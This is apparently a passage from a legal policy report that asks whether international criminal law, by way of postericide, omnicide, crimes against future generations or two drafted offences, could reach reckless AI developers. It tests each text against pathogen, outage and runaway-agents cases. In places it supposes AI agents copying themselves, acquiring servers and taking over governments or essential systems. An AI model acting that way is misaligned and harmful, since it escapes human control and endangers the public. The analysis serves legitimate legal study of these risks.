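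Campaigners have used the negotiations to press for additions such as gender apartheid and forced marriage, and a government could also propose an AI offence. But adding it to the list of acts would not cover a reckless developer, because every act on the list must form part of an attack on civilians. States would have to remove that condition for AI alone, though it is what separates a crime against humanity from an ordinary murder or an industrial accident.

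## A rewritten ecocide or a separate crime against humanity's future

Crimes against humanity require an attack on civilians, so states that wanted to punish reckless AI developers would need a crime without that condition. They could keep the structure of ecocide but protect people instead of the environment, or they could write a separate crime about threats to humanity as a whole. Scholars and campaigners have proposed postericide, omnicide and crimes against future generations, which could serve as models for a separate crime, though none is specifically about AI.

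### Postericide

McKinnon's proposed crime covers intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity. McKinnon considers two measures of nearness, the number of people left and the time left before the last of them die, but either can mislead. Humanity's ancestors in East Africa may once have numbered between 2,000 and 5,000, few enough for one disease to kill them all, yet they survived for millennia. An accident at a particle accelerator, by contrast, might kill billions tomorrow. McKinnon also imagines a tiny future population that is quite safe because a benign AI manages human reproduction.

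In her view, postericide depends on whether an *extinction mechanism* is at work. This is a process capable of shrinking the world's population quickly or killing everyone within a short time, and it would end the species if it continued. A person commits postericide by creating such a mechanism or making an existing one worse.

The attack in the pathogen case is not an extinction mechanism, because it kills 40,000 people in one city and does not spread further. A virus that spread worldwide and killed nearly everyone it infected would be one. Runaway agents that only copy themselves and rent more servers threaten nobody's life, but agents trying to make such a virus might qualify. If AI systems permanently took over every government and kept people healthy and well fed, there would be no extinction mechanism, though many people would call the result an existential catastrophe.

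McKinnon illustrates the crime with two imagined climate disasters. In one, an American president who dismisses climate science withdraws the country from the Paris Agreement, China follows, and the world eventually warms by 7°C. In the other, a fossil-fuel company cools the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere, then collapses in a financial crash, and temperatures soar when the spraying stops. She does not claim to show who would be guilty in either story. Both involve long chains of events and many other people's decisions. This suggests that "fit to bring about" could cover conduct much more remote from the harm than the 2021 definition of ecocide does, since that definition requires the accused's own acts to be likely to cause the damage.

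### Why McKinnon relies on human security

The obvious reason to fear near extinction is that it could lead to total extinction. McKinnon discusses three explanations of why that would be bad:

- The survival of the species might be good in itself, perhaps in the way that a beautiful thing is.
- Extinction would prevent good things in the future. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the less deadly war, partly because extinction would end all future human experience and progress in knowledge.
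- People's present projects may depend on others living after them. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks readers to imagine that an asteroid will destroy the Earth 30 days after their own deaths. He thinks many would lose interest in cancer research, and even in everyday pleasures.

McKinnon accepts that some of these explanations may be true, but she doubts that international criminal law exists to protect beauty, the progress of knowledge or people's sense of purpose. She therefore bases the crime on *human security*, meaning reliable access to what people need for a decent life. She cites a 1994 United Nations report that divides human security into seven areas: income, food, health, the environment, personal safety, community and politics.

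Security also depends on the future, since being safe today is worth little to someone who will probably be attacked tomorrow. This helps McKinnon's argument cover sudden extinction, because people's safety would have become unreliable before the extinction, even if nobody noticed the danger.

McKinnon treats security as a public good, which people enjoy together, because treating it as a duty that each individual owes to every other leads to odd results. Under such a duty, if most people freely decided not to have children and humanity dwindled, each of them would have violated everyone else's right to security, and McKinnon does not want to call them rights violators.

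However, human security justifies a wider crime than the one she proposes. She acknowledges that a tyrannical world government could damage human security globally and for generations, but treats near extinction as a distinct case. An outage that cut several countries off from food and medicine would also damage most of the seven areas of human security. Her argument is a good reason to criminalise threats of near extinction, but a weaker one to limit the crime to them.

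### How postericide fits theories of international crime

McKinnon tests her proposal against three accounts of what international criminal law is for.

| Theory | When international law may intervene | Does postericide fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Larry May | A state fails to protect people's physical security, and a state or similar body attacks victims because of their group | Only without the group requirement |
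| Andrew Altman and Christopher Wellman | A state commits or permits widespread or systematic violations of basic rights | Yes, because near extinction threatens everyone's rights |
| Antony Duff | People answer to humanity for wrongs that concern the whole human community | Yes |

May thinks that attacking people for their group membership harms humanity itself. An extinction threat is hard to fit into this theory because it does not single anyone out by religion or nationality, so McKinnon drops the part about group membership. McKinnon sides with Altman and Wellman, who reply to May that the Holocaust harmed the humanity of its Jewish victims, which is different from harming humanity as a whole.

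Duff's theory is the most useful to her because it can include future people. In one version, people alive today answer to later generations as members of the same human community. In the other, they answer to each other, because treating one another justly includes preserving just institutions for those who come later.

These theories show that postericide would suit the purposes of international criminal law, but a court would need more detail. McKinnon says little about which individuals would be responsible for a company's or a government's conduct. In The New Institute's interview *What is hope to you?*, she argues that some people would be vicariously liable for what large organisations do. If that meant convicting a chief executive who was not personally reckless, it would conflict with the fault requirement in her definition.

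### Omnicide

Omnicide is the intentional destruction of humanity. The proponent of making it a crime wants a specialised convention against it, and considers this urgent because new technologies with both peaceful and harmful uses could allow many governments and private groups to cause human extinction on their own. The proponent also insists that omnicide is not just a special case of genocide or crimes against humanity.

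The Rome Statute's definitions support that claim. Genocide requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group "as such", meaning that the killer chooses victims because they belong to it. Someone who wants to kill everyone does not choose victims this way, though a prosecutor might argue that this is genocide many times over, since that person also wants to destroy every nation. Extermination, as a crime against humanity, requires a state or organisational policy, so it would not cover someone acting alone.

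A crime of omnicide would close both gaps. It would apply to a lone biologist who used an AI model to design a virus meant to kill everyone, and prosecutors would always have to charge an attempt or a plan, because no one would be left to hold a trial if the killing succeeded. But the crime would not cover recklessness. AI developers generally do not want humanity to die out, so a developer who knowingly took a large risk of extinction for profit would not be guilty.

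### Crimes against future generations

The third proposal protects particular groups of people and their descendants. According to the World Future Council's *Crimes against Future Generations: A New Approach*, the former International Court of Justice judge Christopher Weeramantry, the campaigner Bianca Jagger and the law professor Marie-Claire Cordonier Segger led the work on it. Jodoin's *Crimes against Future Generations* (2010) sets out the definition that came out of workshops with judges and lawyers between 2007 and 2010.

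It requires one of ten listed acts, committed with knowledge of a "substantial likelihood" of severe consequences for a group's "long-term health, safety, or means of survival". The acts include depriving people of food or water, forcing them from their homes, blocking access to healthcare, and unlawfully polluting air, water or soil with dangerous substances or organisms. A residual category covers similar acts that intentionally put people in grave danger. In the form used earlier for ecocide, the crime requires:

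**a listed act, with knowledge of a substantial likelihood of [severe AND long-term consequences for an identifiable group]**

| | Crimes against future generations | 2021 definition of ecocide |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood the accused must know of | Substantial | Substantial |
| Likely harm | Severe, to a group's long-term health, safety or means of survival | Severe and either widespread or long-term |
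| Protected object | Identifiable groups of civilians | The environment |
| Conduct | One of ten listed acts | Any unlawful or wanton act |
| Harm that must already have happened | Usually harm to living people | None |

Both texts use the phrase "substantial likelihood", which Jodoin takes from the Yugoslavia tribunal's rules on people who order crimes. He explains that the accused's conduct need not be the only cause of the consequences. This would help a prosecutor whose case depended on what attackers did with a released model.

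The harm wording differs more, because "long-term" is required here, whereas in ecocide it is an alternative to "widespread". The crime would therefore cover few terrible but brief disasters. The list also includes causing "widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment", which requires all three conditions, a strict rule that the Panel later rejected.

A crime against future generations is partly an endangerment offence, so a court could convict before the long-term consequences appeared. But every listed act except environmental destruction requires harm or danger to people alive now. Jodoin accepts that the crime therefore does not cover conduct that affects only later generations.

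Humanity as a whole would not count as a protected group. The definition covers groups identifiable by geography, nationality, religion, gender or similar grounds, and Jodoin describes them as discrete or specific populations. The inhabitants of one city would qualify. If everyone were threatened, a prosecutor could charge the danger to one country's population. That would work in court, but the charge would leave out the danger to everyone else.

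Other writers have taken up the idea, including Dangor, whose *Amending the Rome Statute and Peoples* proposes a crime against both present and future generations. The new name avoids suggesting that all the victims are unborn.

### Two illustrative drafts

None of these proposals was designed to cover the full range of AI disasters. The two texts below are illustrations written for this report, and no state or scholar has proposed them. The *adapted draft* follows the structure of the 2021 definition, with changes to address the problems described in earlier sections. The *separate draft* covers only threats to humanity's survival or its ability to govern itself.

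**Adapted draft: grave endangerment through AI**

1. A person commits this crime by unlawful or wanton acts in developing, releasing or running AI systems, knowing of a substantial likelihood that these acts will lead, directly or through other people's use of the systems, to severe and either widespread or long-term damage to human life, essential systems or human control over AI.
2. Damage is *severe* if it is very serious, such as thousands of deaths or the loss of a government or of a system that people need to stay alive.
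3. Severe damage is *widespread* if a large number of people suffer it.
4. Damage is *long-term* if it destroys a community, an institution or an essential system for good, if people could restore what was lost only at extreme cost or after an unreasonably long time, or if the damage keeps recurring and nobody can stop it.
5. *Essential systems* supply electricity, water, food, healthcare or payments.
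6. AI systems damage *human control over AI* when they take over a government, an armed force or an essential system.
7. An act is *unlawful* if international law or most national legal systems prohibit it. *Wanton* has the same meaning as in the 2021 definition of ecocide.

**Separate draft: endangering humanity's future**

1. A person commits this crime by creating or significantly increasing a danger that humanity will come close to extinction or permanently lose the ability to govern itself, either intending that outcome or knowing that the conduct carries a serious and unjustified risk of it.
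2. Humanity *comes close to extinction* when a process is under way that would kill everyone, or nearly everyone, if it continued.
3. Humanity *loses the ability to govern itself* when AI systems or a small group of people hold power over almost all states and nobody else has a realistic way to remove them.
4. A risk may be *serious* even if the outcome is unlikely. Evidence of a serious risk includes an AI system's failure in a safety test that states have adopted for this purpose, if the accused released the system without correcting the fault.

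The adapted draft applies only to AI because a general crime of severe damage to human life would cover nearly every massacre. It also doesn't list specific acts, because a list of today's AI practices would soon be out of date, though Opinio Juris' *A Tale of Two Definitions* (2023) treats the lack of listed acts as one of four elements of the 2021 definition that need strengthening.

The separate draft borrows the idea of a process that leads to extinction from McKinnon. It adds the loss of self-government because AI systems could cause that without killing anyone. Clause 3 covers small groups of people as well as AI systems, since a permanent world dictatorship would be just as hard to escape if its rulers were human. The clause on safety tests follows the narrower offence discussed earlier and would have no effect until states agreed on the tests.

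### The five texts and the three cases

The table shows whether the developer could be guilty under each text, assuming in the outage case that the developer did not order the agents to attack.

| Text | Pathogen case | Outage case | Runaway-agents case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postericide | No, since the attack does not bring humanity near extinction | No, for the same reason | Yes, if the agents could drive humanity towards extinction and the developer was reckless |
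| Omnicide | No | No | No, because the developer does not want to destroy humanity |
| Crimes against future generations | Probably not, since releasing a model is not a listed act | Probably not, since the developer did not cut people off deliberately | No, since the developer has committed no listed act |
| Adapted draft | Yes, if the developer knew that such an attack was substantially likely and the release was unlawful or wanton | Yes, on the same conditions | Only if the developer knew that a takeover or other severe damage was substantially likely |
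| Separate draft | No | No | Yes, if the developer knew of a serious and unjustified risk of near extinction or permanent loss of self-government |

None of the three published proposals covers the developer in the pathogen case. A charge of crimes against future generations would fit the attackers better, because releasing a dangerous organism is close to the listed act of pollution and a city's inhabitants are an identifiable group. Their lawyers could still argue that the attack did not threaten the city's long-term survival.

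The answers would change if the model had helped the attackers make a virus that could kill most of humanity and the developer had known of this danger. Postericide and both drafts could then apply. Omnicide would apply to the attackers if they wanted to kill everyone, but still not to the developer.

The two drafts also differ in how probable the harm must be. A developer who knows that a release has an 80 per cent chance of killing 40,000 people could be guilty only under the adapted draft, while one who knows of a 1 per cent chance of extinction could be guilty only under the separate draft, because 1 per cent is probably not the substantial likelihood that the adapted draft requires. The drafts overlap only when a disaster is both likely and enormous, so states could adopt both.

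### Whether endangering humanity is a different wrong

The case for a separate crime has three premises:

1. Endangering humanity's future is a different wrong from damaging the environment.
2. Its victims include people not yet born.
3. Environmental wording would blur both crimes.

If all three were true, states would have good reason to leave ecocide alone and write something new.

Judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal wrote in the *Erdemović* case that the idea of humanity as a victim in its own right is essential to crimes against humanity. But this idea is an awkward foundation for postericide, because McKinnon follows Altman and Wellman in rejecting it. The difference would have to lie in the damage to everyone's security.

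In *A Theory of Crimes Against Humanity*, Luban (2004) gives another explanation that fits the loss of self-government better. He argues that crimes against humanity attack people's character as political animals, who have to live together under some political organisation that can turn on them. If AI systems permanently ran every government, people would lose their political life even if they lost nothing else. However, Luban is writing about politics gone wrong, which is a different kind of threat from a careless company.

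The case for adapting ecocide is that most AI disasters would not threaten humanity as a whole. The deaths in the pathogen case and the harm to patients in the outage case are familiar kinds of harm, and a crime reserved for the end of humanity would not cover them. Lane and colleagues also show that lawyers can treat the destruction of civilian infrastructure as an international wrong even when it does not threaten the species.

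Supporters of criminalizing ecocide already appeal to human survival. Mackintosh, who served on the Panel, argues in *200 Words to Save the Planet* (2021) that environmental destruction poses "the same existential threat" as genocide or aggression, though it may be slower. But two crimes can respond to the same fear and still protect different things, just as laws against arson and murder both help keep people alive but have different purposes.

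The premise is therefore true of extinction and permanent loss of self-government, but it is not a reason to exclude smaller disasters from international law. A separate crime would need the adapted draft, or something similar, alongside it.

### Whether people not yet born can be victims

A permanent loss of self-government would have future victims in the ordinary sense, because people would be born into it and live without any say in how AI systems or a dictator ruled them. It is much harder to argue that extinction would have future victims, because the people it supposedly deprives of life would never exist, and it is doubtful that someone who never exists can be a victim.

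The non-identity problem arises even for people who would exist. A large event changes who meets whom and when they have children, so the people born under AI rule might never have been born without it. If their lives are worth living, it is hard to say that the developer made them worse off. Gardner argues in *A Deontological Approach to Future Consequences* that people still have harm-based reasons to avoid such acts. Her solution is to distinguish the consequences an act causes from those that follow from it in other ways.

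The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* lists whether present people can owe duties of justice to future people as a central question. A criminal court shouldn't have to answer it before convicting a developer. Duff's theory offers one way to avoid the question, since people can owe it to their contemporaries not to endanger what comes after them. A reckless release would also endanger everyone alive at the time, and those victims are enough for a trial.

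Existing law deals with future harm without naming future victims. The ecocide definition counts lasting damage regardless of who suffers it, and the adapted draft does the same for communities and institutions. Even Jodoin's definition relies mostly on harm to living people. A judge who convicted someone under the adapted draft could treat the effects on later generations as making the crime more serious, without deciding whether unborn people have rights.

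This premise does little to show that a separate crime is necessary, though it supports the case most strongly for the loss of self-government. Naming future generations would still have some symbolic value. In a statement to the first preparatory session for the crimes against humanity treaty, the World Future Council urged states to judge legal decisions by their effect on future generations.

### Whether environmental wording blurs both crimes

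Ecocide's supporters have the strongest interest in whether ecocide is rewritten or a separate crime is created. Gillett and Killean both want ecocide to recognise harm to nature in its own right, and adding payment systems and runaway software to Article 8 ter would move the crime away from that aim.

The mixture would be bad for human victims too. In a trial over the pathogen case, lawyers might spend months on soil samples even though the main question was whether a company had recklessly helped to kill 40,000 people.

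Most of this objection disappears if the adapted crime has its own article. States could leave Article 8 ter as it is and borrow only its structure, which would keep the advantage of familiar terms. The Stop Ecocide Foundation told the ICC's member states in 2021 that its text was "strongly based on precedent".

The familiar wording would help less in court than in negotiations. The adapted draft has to redefine all three terms, so older interpretations based on square kilometres and seasons would be of little use. The ICC Forum comment argues that the terms are too vague for criminal law even when they apply to the environment. Judges might also carry over the environmental meanings out of habit and ask, for example, whether a power grid could recover naturally.

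The separate draft avoids that danger, but it also uses vague terms, such as "serious" risk and "significantly" increasing a danger, and no earlier cases would clarify them. Lawyers who object to ecocide's vagueness would have at least as much reason to object to this draft.

Borrowing can also go the other way. The American Branch of the International Law Association's *Environmental Destruction as a Crime Against Humanity* (2025) would add environmental harm to the draft treaty on crimes against humanity. The proposal evidently rests on the view that a human-centred crime can cover environmental destruction. Gillett worries that such a crime might put people ahead of the environment.

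The third premise is a good reason to keep AI disasters out of the ecocide article, but it does little to justify rejecting the adapted draft.

### Whether prosecutors would ever use the separate crime

A crime limited to extinction or permanent loss of self-government would be hard to enforce. There might be no court afterwards, so a prosecutor would have to act beforehand and prove a danger that has never materialised, often when the accused and their experts sincerely disagree. Years could pass without a charge, and developers might reasonably conclude that the law did not concern them.

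McKinnon replies that prosecution may not be the main point. When The New Institute asked her how postericide could become a real offence, she answered, "I'm not sure that's the real prize." She notes that most architects of genocide never face the ICC, yet the concept of genocide has changed how people judge such conduct, and she hopes postericide could do the same. Jodoin similarly argues that the idea of crimes against future generations could help campaigners and lawmakers even if states never amended the Rome Statute.

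The comparison with genocide is limited because people know what genocide means from cases such as Rwanda and Srebrenica, where courts convicted the killers. A crime against humanity's future would have no such cases at first, and if it never produced any, it might come to look like a slogan.

Clause 4 of the separate draft would make charges more likely. If a company knowingly released a system that had failed an agreed safety test, a prosecutor could act at once. The company could still argue that the failure did not show a serious risk to humanity. States would also have to agree on the tests, which would be difficult because the largest AI developers and their governments would want to influence what the tests required.

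Rare prosecution of the separate crime is less of a problem if the adapted draft exists too. Prosecutors could use the adapted draft for the more likely disasters and reserve the separate crime for the gravest risks. If states would adopt only one text, the adapted draft would protect more people from the harms that courts can prove.

### Whether either should be an international crime

Some opponents would reject both a rewritten ecocide and a separate crime. McKinnon herself concedes that adding postericide could be a mistake if it made international criminal law more fragile. The ICC needs governments to arrest suspects and hand over evidence, and they might resent it for judging their leading technology companies. People could also take an acquittal as permission to take risks, and a conviction based on disputed probabilities could seem arbitrary.

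States have refused to add crimes before. Jodoin reports that when they negotiated the Rome Statute, a majority opposed including terrorism and drug trafficking. They thought the two differed in character from the other crimes, feared overloading the court with less important cases, and believed international cooperation against these crimes already worked.

Only part of this applies to AI. A reckless release that endangers millions of people is at least as grave as drug trafficking. Overload is a real risk, since one trial about a model's capabilities could occupy judges for years. As for cooperation, the American and European laws discussed earlier impose duties on companies, but no comparable system exists for prosecuting reckless developers across borders.

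Regulation is probably the better tool for everyday prevention. An inspector can stop a release within a week, whereas a criminal court usually acts years later. A national rule is also easier to update than a treaty when the technology changes. But national rules depend on governments being willing to enforce them. A developer might move to a country with weaker laws, or might itself be a government. An international crime would be most useful in these situations, because the ICC acts only when national authorities are unwilling or unable to act.

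Either draft would face large political obstacles. Legal experts told Inside Climate News that even ecocide, with an established campaign behind it, remains a long shot and at least years away. A crime aimed at AI would start without such a campaign, and countries that hope to lead the industry would oppose it.

Jodoin is more optimistic because international law has grown in this way before. In 1945 the Allies found that existing law did not cover Nazi atrocities against Germany's own people, so they created a new category of crime, crimes against humanity. But they did this after the atrocities, whereas states would have to agree on a new crime for threats to humanity's survival before any catastrophe had happened.

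States could also act without adding a crime to the ICC's jurisdiction. The omnicide proposal calls for a separate convention, and a similar treaty could require each member to write either draft crime into its national law and to prosecute or extradite suspects. Countries outside the ICC could join, as with the planned treaty on crimes against humanity, but each government would then be responsible for prosecuting its own developers.
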